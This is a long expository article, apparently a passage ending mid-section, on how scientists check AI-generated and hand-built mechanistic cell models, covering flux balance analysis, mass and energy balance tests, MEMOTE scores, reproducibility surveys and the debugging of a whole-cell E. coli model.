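# Verifying AI-Generated Models of Cells That No Scientist Can Fully Inspect

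## What a mechanistic cell model is and why nobody can read one whole

A mechanistic cell model is a computer model that calculates a cell's behavior from an explicit list of parts and interactions, such as the chemical reactions that take place, the genes for the enzymes that drive them, and the speed of each reaction. Biologists use these models to estimate how quickly a bacterium will grow on a given food, which genes it cannot do without, or which change to its DNA would make it produce more of a useful chemical. The smallest models fit on a page, while the largest contain thousands of genes, reactions and numerical settings that their builders gathered from decades of published measurements.

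AI systems have begun to help build these models. In *Reconstruction of human metabolic models with large language models*, Luo, Wang, Moyer and colleagues (2026) used language models and automated checks in the project's code repository to produce Human2, a model of human metabolism. *AlphaGEM enables precise genome-scale metabolic modelling* (2026) describes a toolbox that generates metabolic models of less-studied organisms, using neural networks to help work out what their proteins do.

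Suppose a company working with an obscure yeast receives such a model. It contains 4,000 reactions and 1,000 genes, and it comes with a calculation that deleting three of those genes will make the yeast produce more product. Making and growing the altered strain could take months, so the company has to decide whether to rely on the model. Reading the file would be a good way to check a network of ten reactions, but not this one, partly because the file is so long and partly for reasons that would remain even if the reader had unlimited time.

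### Models built from reaction rates

One way to write a cell down is as a set of differential equations. Take a single reaction in which an enzyme E turns compound A into compound B:

$$\frac{d[B]}{dt} = k_{cat}\,[E]\,\frac{[A]}{K_M + [A]}$$

The left side is the speed at which B accumulates, and square brackets stand for amounts or concentrations. The parameter $k_{cat}$ is the number of conversions one enzyme molecule performs per second when A is plentiful, and $K_M$ is the concentration of A at which the enzyme works at half that speed. If $k_{cat}$ is 50 per second, the cell holds 100 copies of the enzyme, and [A] equals $K_M$, the cell makes 50 × 100 × ½ = 2,500 molecules of B per second. A model of a whole pathway has one equation per compound, which adds a term for each reaction that makes the compound and subtracts a term for each reaction that uses it. A computer then steps all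 the equations forward in time together.

The parameter values are hard to determine. *BioPreDyn-bench*, a collection of test problems for fitting such models, includes one that simulates how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* adapts its central metabolism when its food changes. It has 47 equations and 193 parameters, 178 of which the modeller has to estimate. Two versions of this model exist with somewhat different parameter values, and they give the same simulation results. So at least some of the parameters are not identifiable, meaning that the available measurements cannot determine them uniquely. Someone who checked either version by running it would find nothing wrong.

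### Models built from a list of reactions

A genome-scale metabolic model avoids most of these numbers by leaving out rate laws. It lists the metabolic reactions that an organism's genes make possible, in a form that a computer can use to calculate growth. *What is flux balance analysis?* (Orth, Thiele and Palsson, 2010) describes the standard method for this calculation.

The central object is the stoichiometric matrix, S. It has one row for each compound and one column for each reaction, and each entry is the number of molecules of that compound that the reaction makes (positive) or uses up (negative). Most entries are zero because most reactions involve only a few compounds. The vector v lists the reaction rates, or fluxes. In a steady state, each compound is made as fast as it is used, so Sv = 0. Each rate also has a lower bound l and an upper bound u, for instance because there is a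 limit to how fast the cell can take in sugar.

Large models have more reactions than compounds, which leaves more unknowns than equations and many possible answers. Flux balance analysis picks one by assuming that the cell pursues a goal:

$$\text{maximise } c \cdot v \quad \text{subject to} \quad Sv = 0, \quad l \le v \le u$$

Here c is a list of weights, usually all zeros except for a 1 at the "biomass reaction". This artificial reaction consumes amino acids, fats and other materials in the proportions a growing cell needs, and modellers scale it so that its rate equals the growth rate.

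A toy cell with invented numbers shows the whole procedure. It has two compounds, sugar and ATP (the molecule that carries energy around the cell), and four reactions.

| | v₁ sugar uptake | v₂ fermentation | v₃ respiration | v₄ growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ATP | 0 | +2 | +10 | −10 |

Fermentation gets 2 ATP out of a sugar, respiration gets 10 but needs oxygen, and growth costs one sugar and 10 ATP. The table is the matrix S, and Sv = 0 amounts to two equations:

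$$v_1 - v_2 - v_3 - v_4 = 0$$

$$2v_2 + 10v_3 - 10v_4 = 0$$

The ATP equation gives v₂ = 5v₄ − 5v₃. Substituting that into the sugar equation and rearranging gives

$$v_4 = \frac{v_1 + 4v_3}{6}$$

Growth rises with uptake and with respiration, so it is highest when both are at their limits. Suppose no rate can be negative, uptake cannot exceed 12, and scarce oxygen limits respiration to 3. Then the highest possible growth is (12 + 12)/6 = 4, with fermentation at 5. Fermentation, respiration and growth use 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 sugars, which matches uptake, and fermentation and respiration produce 10 + 30 = 40 ATP, which is what growth needs. Growth falls to 2 without oxygen and rises to 6 when oxygen is plentiful.

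Orth and colleagues computed growth the same way with a small model of *E. coli*. With glucose uptake capped at a realistic level and oxygen unlimited, the model's growth rate was 1.65 per hour, a doubling roughly every 25 minutes. Without oxygen it was 0.47 per hour, a doubling in just under an hour and a half. Both figures agree well with experiments. The method takes so little computation that a modeller can delete genes in pairs and recompute growth each time.

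However, it gives no concentrations, covers only steady states, and in its basic form leaves out regulation, the switching on and off of genes and enzymes. There is also often more than one best answer. If the toy cell had two respiration pathways with the same yield and a shared oxygen supply, growth would be 4 however the cell divided respiration between them, so we could not tell from a correct growth rate which pathway a real cell uses.

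### How large the models are

A whole-cell model is meant to represent the function of every characterised gene in a cell, or a large share of them, over the cell's life cycle. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues built the first one, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with 525 genes, and described it in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012). They divided the cell into 28 processes and gave each its own submodel, using whatever mathematics suited it. For example, they modelled metabolism with flux balance analysis and protein breakdown as a random process. Each submodel runs for one simulated second, the program updates 16 shared variables describing the cell's state, and the loop repeats thousands of times until the cell divides. Simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core, according to the *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*,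 an account of a contest to recover the model's parameters.

This is the simplest free-living cell anyone could find to model, and its model has 1,836 parameters and 1,857 reactions. Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 publications and other sources to build it. The review *Multi-scale models of whole cells* puts the code at nearly 3,000 pages.

The *E. coli* model that Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues (2020) describe in *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* has more than 10,000 equations and 19,119 parameter values, but covers only 1,214 genes, or 43% of the well-annotated ones. In *An atlas of human metabolism*, Robinson, Kocabaş and colleagues (2020) merged earlier models into Human1, which covers only metabolism and has 13,417 reactions and 3,625 genes. The number of reactions changes between releases; *hypeR-GEM*, which links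 measured metabolites to genes, used a later version with 13,026.

At five minutes per reaction, one person would need about 28 forty-hour weeks to read Human1. Tracing each *E. coli* parameter to its source, at ten minutes per parameter, would take about 80 weeks. Both estimates are probably too low, since a single enzyme measurement can take an afternoon to track down and understand.

People built all of these models, so unreadable models predate AI authorship. Experts also seem to have missed many errors in the ordinary course of their work. When Robinson and colleagues assembled Human1, they rebalanced 3,226 reaction equations and deleted or switched off 576 reactions that broke conservation of mass or energy or served no purpose. The models they started from had been in use for years, and the team pointed out that errors can go uncorrected for that long when a model exists only as a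 file attached to a paper. Smaller models have problems too. *Making Models That Matter* (Hancock, Anton and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 survey of 455 models in a public database, 37% of which could not be reproduced even after extensive curation.

### Three obstacles to inspection

Length is the most obvious obstacle and the easiest to overcome. A biochemist can read each line of Human1 and check whether the reaction exists and whether its atoms balance. Ten biochemists can split the list, and a program can do some of the checks on every line. Hancock and colleagues recommend building models from separate modules with clear interfaces, which makes the work easier to divide.

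A harder obstacle is that some behaviour appears only when the parts run together. In the *M. genitalium* simulations, the time a cell took to start copying its DNA varied by 64% from cell to cell, and the time it took to finish copying once it had started varied by 39%, but the length of the whole cell cycle varied by only 9%. Karr and colleagues concluded that the cycle varies less because a cell that starts late has had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so it copies faster and catches up. They hypothesised that the same happens in the real bacterium. This behaviour comes from the interaction between the submodels for metabolism and DNA copying, so even a person who read each submodel with perfect care could easily miss it.

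Errors are also hard to find by reading a model one part at a time. Macklin and colleagues took every parameter value from measurements on *E. coli*, but their first simulated cells took 125 minutes to double, compared with 44 for real cells. To find the parameters responsible, they ran 20,000 short simulations, each with a random tenth of the parameters raised or lowered fivefold. They had to change that many at once because the parameters interact so much that changing fewer had no observable effect. A reader going down the list would have found a respectable source for each number, so adding more readers would not have helped much.

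The toy cell also has this property, and is small enough that it is easy to see. If an AI system reconstructs three of the cell's four reactions correctly and omits the other, the network is 75% right. If the missing reaction is fermentation, growth is 3 instead of 4. If it is respiration, growth is 2, and if it is sugar uptake, the cell is dead. The fraction of correct reactions is therefore a rather poor guide to how the network will behave. This matters for judging language models, which produce partly correct networks like this one. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* reports that they recovered 64–91% of the reactions in *E. coli*'s core metabolism, but that those reactions were not enough to predict growth on a variety of foods.

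Some models cannot be read line by line. A "virtual cell" here means a neural network trained on cell measurements to predict how cells respond to perturbations, which are deliberate changes such as silencing a gene or adding a drug. Its file contains weights, which are numbers set by training. No individual weight stands for an enzyme or a reaction, so biochemists could not check the model by dividing the file among themselves.

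AI is used in cell biology in three ways, and these obstacles affect each differently. Language models and other learning systems write or repair reaction networks, which are legible but long and full of interactions. *Beyond Action Entropy* (2026) addresses repair. Trained models predict how cells respond, including to perturbations absent from the training data, which is the task *MechPert* (2026) addresses. These models may have no stated mechanism to inspect. AI systems also propose mechanisms in ordinary prose. Anyone in the field can read such a proposal in a minute, but reading it doesn't show whether it is true.

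### Five terms for checking a model

If scientists can't verify a model by reading it, they need other checks, and it helps to keep modellers' terms for those checks distinct. Suppose an AI system supplies the four-reaction toy as a model of a real bacterium, and a laboratory wants to use it to predict growth as oxygen runs low.

Verification, in the strict sense, means checking that a model was built and solved correctly. Some mistakes are obvious. If someone types +10 instead of −10 in the growth column, ATP has no way to leave the system, so every rate has to be zero. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Typing 100 instead of 10 for the yield of respiration raises the computed growth from 4 to about 10.9, which looks like a healthy, fast-growing cell. Verification catches slips of this kind, but a model can pass and still be wrong about biology. *A Protocol for the Automatic Construction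 of Highly Curated Genome-Scale Models* (Marin de Mas, Herand and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that balances reaction equations automatically. When it cannot balance one by changing the proportions, it adds water, hydrogen ions, metal ions or similar extras and tries again. The resulting equation may be correct, or it may balance only because the program added something that isn't part of the real reaction.

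Calibration means adjusting parameters until the model reproduces known data. Suppose the laboratory grows the bacterium with little oxygen and measures a growth rate of 3, but the model gives 4. Raising the ATP required for growth from 10 to 14 brings the model to exactly 3. Keeping that requirement at 10 and cutting the yield of respiration from 10 to 6 also gives exactly 3. Neither match is evidence that the model is right, because the modeller chose the parameters to produce it.

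Held-out data are measurements that nobody used to build or adjust the model. For growth with no oxygen, the two versions make different predictions, 1.5 from the first and 2 from the second. If the laboratory now measures 1.6, the first version looks better. But once the modeller has used that measurement to choose between the versions, it no longer counts as held-out, and testing the chosen version requires a new measurement. Karr and colleagues kept this distinction. They first confirmed that their model reproduced its training data, such as the doubling time, and then compared it with independent datasets.

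Validation means checking whether the model agrees with the real system for a stated use. For example, a good prediction of growth without oxygen supports using the toy model for questions about oxygen, but it lends very little support to a calculation about deleting genes, which is what the company with the yeast needs.

A baseline is a deliberately simple prediction that a model must beat for its accuracy to be meaningful. For the oxygen question, one baseline is "growth stays at 3". The measured value was 1.6, and the model's prediction was much closer. Baselines can be much harder to beat than they sound. Many tests of cell models ask which genes are essential, meaning the organism can't grow without them in the stated conditions. If 80 of the 100 genes in a test are dispensable, someone who knows no biology can score 80% by answering "still grows" every time, which is better than a model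 with thousands of reactions that scores 78%.

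## Checks that need no experiment

The company with the yeast model can start testing it without growing any yeast. Some errors break rules that hold in every organism, such as the conservation of atoms, and a computer can check 4,000 reactions for these errors in minutes. The checks work the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the model, and whether or not anyone has read it.

### Atoms, charges and masses

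The simplest check takes one reaction at a time. A program looks up the chemical formula of each compound, counts the atoms on each side and adds up the electric charges. For example, cells spend ATP through this reaction, where Pᵢ stands for phosphate:

$$\text{ATP} + \text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{ADP} + \text{P}_i + \text{H}^+$$

In the forms these compounds take inside a cell, ATP has 12 hydrogen atoms and water has 2, so the left side has 14. On the right side, ADP has 12, phosphate has 1, and the free hydrogen ion adds 1, which also makes 14. The charge is −4 on the left and −3 − 2 + 1 = −4 on the right. If a modeller forgets the hydrogen ion, neither the hydrogen atoms nor the charge will balance.

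The result depends on the formulas and charges in the file. MEMOTE, a free program that runs many such checks on metabolic models, fails any reaction in which a compound has no formula, according to the documentation in memote's *test_consistency*. A failure may therefore only mean that data are missing. A reaction can also pass because the data are wrong. Mostolizadeh, Mier and Dräger (2025), in *MCC*, describe building a model of a bacterium from the human nose in which, at one stage, every compound had a charge of zero. The charges in every reaction therefore balanced, although real ATP is charged. Correcting the charges makes a model more accurate, but it can make reactions fail that passed before.

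Another check needs no formulas at all. It asks whether any set of positive masses could make every reaction balance at once. If m is a row of masses, one per compound, and S is the stoichiometric matrix, the model is stoichiometrically consistent when there is an m such that

$$m \cdot S = 0, \quad m_i > 0 \text{ for every compound } i$$

*Integration of metabolic databases for the reconstruction of genome-scale metabolic networks* gives an example of two reversible reactions that cannot both be right. One converts A to B, and the other converts A to B + C. The first requires A and B to have the same mass, and the second requires A to have the same mass as B and C together, so C would have to weigh nothing. A model that includes both reactions can produce C from nothing by splitting A into B and C, turning B back into A, and repeating.

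Many published models fail this check. *PSAMM*, a paper on software for analysing metabolic models, reports that only 18 of 57 passed. The check is better at detecting an error than at locating it. In one failing model, the program traced the problem to hydrogen ions, but these appeared in 460 reactions, so knowing the compound was not much help. The error came from two reactions that were identical except that one had two extra hydrogen ions. According to *Pathway-Consensus Approach to Metabolic Network Reconstruction for Pseudomonas putida KT2440*, a model of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* had 668 compounds that the network could create or destroy. One of them, coenzyme A, disappeared because it was missing from the products of a single reaction.

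Errors of this sort can produce impossible results. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* started from a network that pooled the reactions of 108 models. That network allowed a cell to make 100 molecules of acetate from one molecule of glucose. The limit is 3, because glucose has six carbon atoms and acetate has two. An AI system that collects reactions from many papers and databases could easily have the same problem, because it also pools sources that nobody designed to fit together.

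### Blocked reactions and units

A blocked reaction is one that can never run in the model. Suppose someone gives the toy cell a new reaction that turns sugar into a compound X, and no reaction uses X. In a steady state X cannot pile up, so the new reaction's rate must be zero. To find such reactions, a program lets the cell take in and release everything the model allows, then computes the highest and lowest possible rates of each reaction. If both are zero, the reaction is blocked.

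Sometimes a blocked reaction is real but a neighbouring one is missing, which can easily happen in partly complete networks like those in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*. In other cases the blocked reaction does not belong in the model. In *Development of a Genome-Scale Metabolic Model of Clostridium thermocellum*, Garcia, Thompson and colleagues (2020) updated a model of a bacterium that lives without oxygen and found blocked reactions that used oxygen. An automated step in building the earlier version had apparently added them.

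After the update, 35% of the reactions in the model were still blocked, compared with 10% in a recent model of *E. coli*. Scientists know far more about *E. coli*, so the share of blocked reactions partly measures how well they know the organism. A modeller can also lower this share without improving the model, by deleting every blocked reaction, including real ones whose neighbouring reactions are missing.

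Models built from rate equations can be checked for consistent units. In the enzyme equation from the previous section, $k_{cat}$ is per second, the enzyme is a number of molecules, and the fraction has no unit, so the result is in molecules per second, as it should be. If someone leaves [A] out of the top of the fraction, the units no longer match. Software can check units automatically for models in CellML, a file format that attaches a unit to every variable, as Tatka, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology*. A misplaced decimal point leaves the units unchanged, so the check cannot detect it.

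### Energy from nothing

A cell has to consume food to make ATP. Some models contain a set of reactions, called an energy-generating cycle, that makes ATP without any food. Because flux balance analysis maximises growth, its solution will usually include such a cycle if one exists.

Two reactions are enough to make one. Leaving out water and hydrogen ions, they are:

1. A + ADP + phosphate → B + ATP
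2. B → A

If A and B contain the same atoms in a different arrangement and carry the same charge, both reactions balance. They are also stoichiometrically consistent, because with masses of 6 for A and B, 4 for ADP, 1 for phosphate and 5 for ATP, each side of reaction 1 totals 11 and each side of reaction 2 totals 6. But if the cell runs one after the other, it gets A back and has turned ADP and phosphate into ATP without an energy source. The matrix S doesn't reveal this problem because it has no entry for energy.

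Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues (2017), in *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks*, describe a test for this:

1. Set all uptake to zero, so that the cell has no food.
2. Add a reaction that spends ATP: ATP → ADP + phosphate.
3. Use flux balance analysis to find the highest possible rate of that reaction, $v_d$.
4. If the answer is above zero, the model makes energy from nothing.

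The spending reaction is necessary because without it ATP would pile up, which the steady-state rule forbids, so the cycle could not run and would go undetected. In the example, the steady state of A requires $v_1 = v_2$ and that of ATP requires $v_1 = v_d$, so all three rates can rise together until they reach a limit. Fritzemeier and colleagues capped every rate except the spending reaction's at 1, which would make the answer here 1 instead of 0.

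| Check | Result for the two reactions |
|---|---|
| Atoms and charges | Pass: both sides match |
| Positive masses | Pass: 11 = 11 and 6 = 6 |
| Blocked reactions | Pass: both can run if anything in the model spends ATP |
| Energy from nothing | Fail: $v_d$ = 1 |

The same thing happens in real models. The *P. putida* model contained loops that charged NADH and NADPH, two other molecules that carry energy. The consistency check did not find them, because turning NADP into NADPH does not create or destroy either compound. Fritzemeier and colleagues found one cycle that is almost as simple as the example. One reaction uses ATP and attaches sulfate to part of it. Another reverses this and recovers the ATP, but also charges a molecule of GTP, another energy carrier. Both reactions appeared in 99 of the 195 models they took from ModelSEED, a service that builds models automatically from genome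 sequences.

Fritzemeier and colleagues tested 350 models, using 15 forms of stored energy, and 68% failed at least one test. The failure rate was 95% for ModelSEED and 66% for MetaNetX, which gathers models from several databases, but only 4% for BiGG, whose models were mostly refined carefully by hand. The BiGG figure is less impressive than it looks, because 54 of its 79 models were versions of a single *E. coli* model whose builders had already switched off six reactions to stop it making energy from nothing. When the team switched those reactions back on, they found cycles.

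Among the models the team could repair by removing reactions, 92% predicted slower growth afterwards, typically by more than 25%. One yeast model in the survey had at least 33 separate cycles. Most cycles in published models are too complex to spot by eye.

A repaired model can pass the test even if the repair was wrong. The A and B example has at least two possible repairs, deleting reaction 2 or making it consume an ATP. Both bring $v_d$ down to zero, but only the second lets the cell turn B into A, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the real enzyme. The repair program that Fritzemeier and colleagues used often suggested deleting ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP during respiration. That removes most of the cycles but also the cell's normal way of making energy, so the team ran the search again with that enzyme protected. Sometimes all the reactions in a cycle are real,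 but its two halves run under different conditions, and the error is to let both run at once.

### MEMOTE and its score

Many of these checks are simple to run but easy to forget, so a large group of modellers put them into one program, MEMOTE. *MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing* (Lieven, Beber and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in four areas. Stoichiometry tests check for inconsistencies, blocked reactions and energy produced from nothing. Basic tests check whether the file contains the expected parts, including formulas, charges and the rules that connect genes to reactions. Biomass tests check whether the model can make the materials for growth and whether it grows. Annotation tests look for standard labels, such as database identifiers that let a reader or another program determine exactly which compound an entry refers to. MEMOTE can also rerun all the tests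 after every edit, which would be useful when an AI system edits the model faster than people can review the changes.

The program combines the test results into one percentage. According to memote's *Understanding the reports*, it multiplies each result $s_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect model.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} \quad \text{with each } s_i \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

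The score includes only tests that apply to any organism, which cover mass, charge and stoichiometric balance and the presence of annotations. The quality of the biomass reaction is reported but not scored, since some models have no such reaction. Lieven and colleagues gave extra weight to consistency, on the grounds that inconsistent models can waste researchers' time. They did the same for labels from the Systems Biology Ontology (SBO), a standard vocabulary that marks an entry as, for example, a gene, a simple chemical or a transport reaction.

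Nègre, Larhlimi and Bertrand (2023), in *Reconciliation and evolution of Penicillium rubens genome-scale metabolic networks*, point out that a complete set of SBO labels guarantees 25% of the score, so two files with exactly the same reactions can differ by 25 points. *Whole‐genome sequencing and genome‐scale metabolic modeling of Chromohalobacter canadensis 85B* reports that a draft model scored 37%, mainly because of poor annotation. The software that built the draft had put its annotations in a notes field, which MEMOTE doesn't read. After the team moved annotations to the right fields, added more and corrected the model, the score rose to 70%. Some of that gain reflects better biology, but the total score doesn't show how much.

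Real improvements can also leave the score unchanged. *High-quality genome-scale metabolic network reconstruction of probiotic bacterium Escherichia coli Nissle 1917* describes a model whose builders corrected mass and charge balances by hand and added annotations, yet its total MEMOTE score matched that of an earlier model of the same strain. The builders had not updated the SBO labels, and they had used the letter R for proteins attached to some compounds, which MEMOTE counted as imbalances.

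Annotation is still useful, because a second team needs the labels to compare the model with others or build on it, and helping people reuse models was one of MEMOTE's main purposes. But someone who wants to know whether a model is sound should look at the individual results, not the total. This applies especially to AI-generated models, because software can fill in labels in bulk without making the model any more accurate about the cell.

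Lieven and colleagues ran MEMOTE on 10,780 models from seven collections. About 70% of the published models outside the BiGG database had at least one compound whose mass did not balance. Three collections from modern automated pipelines were stoichiometrically consistent, but in some models from an older automated collection, up to half of the network was not. In most collections, 10–30% of reactions were blocked. Lieven and colleagues did not consider this a sign of poor quality in itself, but suggested that more than 50% could point to a real problem. About 15% of reactions had no gene attached, rising to 85% in some groups of published models.

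A model can conserve mass perfectly and still make unlimited free energy, as the example with A and B shows. Automated pipelines could therefore do well here even though ModelSEED did very badly in the energy test. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models from different years.

### Re-running published models

Another check is whether a model produces the results its authors published. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues did this by hand in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling* (2021), the survey mentioned in the previous section. It covered 455 models built from differential equations and published in 152 journals. The researchers rebuilt each model from the description in its paper or checked the file its authors had submitted, then ran it in different software from the original. They counted a model as reproduced if it matched at least one of the paper's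 main simulation figures, allowing small deviations that did not affect the paper's conclusion.

Even by this lenient standard, only 233 models (51%) worked as described. The curators got another 40 to work by finding the mistake themselves. Some papers had a minus sign instead of a plus, or 0.01 instead of 0.001. Others gave a concentration in micromoles instead of nanomoles, a thousandfold error that a check on dimensions would miss because both are amounts. For 90 models, the team also tried to contact the authors. They got answers for 27 and could then reproduce 13 more. The remaining 169 models (37%) never worked, most often because parameter values or starting concentrations were missing. In 70 cases, the team could not work out why.

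The sample was not random. Curators were less likely to select models that looked hopeless at first glance, so the true failure rate is probably higher. Each model took about a week of work, which adds up to almost nine years for one person to check all 455. The largest model had only about 200 components, and larger models failed somewhat more often.

Some of the rescues also deserve caution. If a curator changes a value until the figure comes out right, the match is a kind of calibration. *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues, 2025) quotes a curator's note on one model that two values "were changed to 0.1 and 0.1 by trial and error". The match is weak evidence that the model's authors used those values.

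Smith and colleagues automated part of the process. They took 1,055 models from BioModels, the database behind the 2021 survey, and ran each one in up to five simulation programs to see whether the results agreed. They found hundreds of errors, many in the files that tell a program which simulation to run. Almost all of these existing files pointed to a model file that did not exist, and nobody seems to have noticed because nobody had tried to use them. After many rounds of repairs, at least two programs gave the same results for 88% of the models.

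Programs sometimes disagreed even when the model was not at fault. For the first model in the database, one program computed negative concentrations, which are impossible. It handled a numerical setting differently from the other program, and its developers changed the program. Agreement also had a narrower meaning than in the 2021 survey, because the team had no record of the original simulation for 579 models and instead ran a generic one that did not correspond to any figure in the models' papers.

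Language models could in principle take over the slow work of turning a paper into a working model. Zardo, Lauria and Tomasoni (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for automated systems biology model replication*, tested this at COSBI, a computational biology centre in Italy. One AI agent wrote a model from the text of a paper, a program simulated it, and if the simulation produced an error, another agent revised the model. The team tried six language models on 75 papers, three times each, and compared the results with versions prepared by experts. They counted a replication as accurate if at least one simulated curve was within a factor of two of the reference on average.

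The best language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, produced a model that ran 97% of the time, but an accurate one only 34.5% of the time. Almost two-thirds of the models that ran were therefore wrong, even by a very forgiving standard. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the revising agent responds to simulation errors until the model runs, and then gets no signal that the curves are wrong. Checking whether a model runs is fairly useful for a person's work, but much less informative when a system has already revised the model until it ran.

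Some of the failures were due to information missing from the papers. Averaged over all six language models, accuracy was 23.3% with the papers' supplementary files and 8.7% without them, which is consistent with the earlier finding that missing values are the main obstacle. Newer language models did better than older ones from the same company, so these results apply only to the six tested and will soon be out of date.

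Re-running a model tests whether it reproduces the results in the paper it came from. Tatka and colleagues, who reviewed the credibility standards that bodies such as NASA apply to simulations, say that a model nobody can reproduce is not credible. But a reproducible model is not necessarily credible, because a faithful copy of a mistaken model will reproduce the same figures.

### Wrong models that pass

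Passing all of these checks rules out some impossibilities, such as making carbon or energy from nothing, but not all. For example, the checks would not catch the earlier typing error that gave the toy cell 100 ATP per sugar from respiration instead of 10. With ADP and phosphate included, the equation still balances, because 100 of each go in and 100 ATP come out. The energy test also fails to detect the error, because it cuts off the sugar supply, and respiration cannot run without sugar, whatever its yield.

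A model can also be physically possible but describe the wrong cell. Someone could take an excellent model of *E. coli*, change the organism's name and send it to the company as a model of its yeast. The atoms would still balance, the energy test would still give zero, and the MEMOTE score would stay high because the tests that count towards it are designed to work for any organism. An AI system that fills gaps in a model of an obscure yeast with reactions from better-known species would make a milder version of this mistake, and the checks would miss it too.

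A well-formed model can still make predictions that are far from how a living cell behaves. The *Clostridium thermocellum* model's consistency score in MEMOTE was close to 100%, and Garcia and colleagues took its high scores as a sign of quality. They also compared its predictions with the growth of a mutant strain that cannot grow in the usual medium. The model correctly predicted zero growth in that medium, although they had removed a reaction partly to get that result. When they added the compound fumarate to the simulated medium, the model predicted that the mutant would grow at 726% of the normal strain's rate, but the mutant did not grow in the laboratory.

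## Testing the parts of a model and how they fit together

The failed growth prediction for *Clostridium thermocellum* revealed that something in the model was wrong, but not which of its many reactions was responsible. Modellers can narrow the search by dividing a model into parts, testing each part against its own measurements, writing down exactly what passes between the parts, and then testing the assembled whole. For a bacterium, the division might look like this:

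| Part | What it computes | Measurements that can test it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | RNA copies made from each gene | RNA counts and half-lives | RNA |
| Translation | Proteins made from the RNA | Protein counts, ribosome speed | Enzymes, ribosomes |
| Metabolism | Rates of chemical reactions | Enzyme speeds, compound concentrations | Energy, building blocks |
| Replication | Start and progress of DNA copying | Timing of DNA copying | Extra gene copies |

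An expert on ribosomes can check translation without knowing much about DNA copying. Experts could divide the checking of an AI-generated model in the same way, so nobody would have to understand all of it at once. They would still need to test the whole model, because parts that look fine separately can fail when combined.

### A cell that grew too slowly

Macklin and colleagues built their *E. coli* model to find out whether decades of published measurements were cross-consistent, meaning that different kinds of data lead to the same conclusion when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell has to make protein containing 900 million amino acids before it divides. If it has 15,000 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins, and each adds 20 amino acids per second, this takes 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. With 6,000 ribosomes it takes 125 minutes. If one laboratory consistently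 counted 6,000 ribosomes and another consistently measured a 50-minute doubling time, repeating either experiment wouldn't reveal the conflict, but this calculation would.

The real model had a conflict of this kind, which made its simulated cells take 125 minutes to double instead of 44. Parameter values borrowed from other species did not cause this problem, though they could have caused a similar one in the *Mycoplasma genitalium* model, where only 27.5% of the values came from that organism.

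Macklin and colleagues looked for the cause with the 20,000 simulations mentioned earlier, each covering ten seconds of a cell's life. They changed each parameter in about 2,000 runs, raising it in half and lowering it in the rest. They then subtracted the average growth rate in the lowered runs from the average in the raised runs. The other parameters varied at random in both groups, so their effects mostly averaged out. The parameters with the largest effects involved ribosomes, RNA polymerase (the enzyme that copies genes into RNA), enzymes that break RNA down, and a metabolic enzyme called CdsA.

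Making more ribosomes or more RNA polymerase alone did not fix the growth rate, but making more of both did. The team still had to decide which numbers to change, because the supply of ribosomes depends on several parameters. They asked three questions about each candidate:

1. Do independent measurements support its current value?
2. Would changing it correct the doubling time?
3. Would the cell then contain realistic numbers of ribosomes and RNA polymerases?

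The best candidates were the probabilities of making RNA from the genes for RNA polymerase and ribosomes, which varied between experiments. The team recalculated these probabilities from the measured doubling time. Those for the RNA polymerase genes roughly doubled. Those for some ribosomal genes more than tripled, while others fell. The team lowered the probabilities for all other genes to about 89% of their original values to keep total RNA the same.

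### Enzyme measurements that conflict

The team had also collected 639 measurements describing the speeds of 404 metabolic reactions. The model searched for reaction rates that matched these measurements while keeping the cell's stocks of each compound in balance. With all the measurements included, the simulated cell used its sugar too inefficiently to grow at the known rate. Removing the limits on two enzymes, succinate dehydrogenase and fumarate reductase, allowed it to grow.

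The simulated reaction rates then agreed well with a separate dataset, except for two reactions in the citric acid cycle, a central pathway for getting energy from food. The team identified eight enzyme limits that might be responsible and ran simulations with every combination of keeping and removing them, 256 in all. All the combinations that agreed well with both the measured reaction rates and the growth per unit of sugar left out the limits on the same four enzymes. The values for those four limits were therefore inconsistent with the rest of the data.

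One of them, NADH dehydrogenase, gives some reason to believe the model. A newer, more sensitive measurement of its speed, which the team had not used to build the model, was about 23 times higher than earlier ones and closer to the speed in the corrected simulation. Membrane proteins like this enzyme are difficult to study outside the cell, so even careful earlier measurements could have been wrong for a living cell.

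After the corrections, 215 of 380 reaction rates were within 5% of the values calculated from the enzyme measurements. Another 33 reactions had a rate of zero because the model did not yet include anything that used their products. Macklin and colleagues concluded that most of the data were consistent with each other.

### Essential proteins that disappear

Some results that looked like errors may not have been errors. In the simulations, the cell made RNA from more than half of its genes less than once per cell cycle, including 72 essential ones. It could usually rely on proteins it had made earlier, but 23 essential proteins were absent at times.

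One example is an enzyme that helps make folates, a family of vitamins the cell needs. The simulated cell had about 44 copies of the enzyme on average but sometimes none. It survived because it had a stock of a folate compound, which ran down while the enzyme was missing and refilled quickly when the enzyme returned. Other researchers have observed infrequent gene activity in real bacteria and found that stocks of some compounds can change 50- to 170-fold, so the explanation is plausible. The evidence that cells can survive for a while without this particular enzyme comes from the simulation.

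Someone checking only the protein part might well have treated a count of zero as a bug and "corrected" it, but the assembled model provided a reason to keep the zero.

### Protein half-lives predicted and then measured

The most convincing test concerned how long proteins last. In a steadily growing population, a cell makes each protein as fast as it loses it, on average:

$$k\,m = P\left(\frac{\ln 2}{T} + \frac{\ln 2}{h}\right)$$

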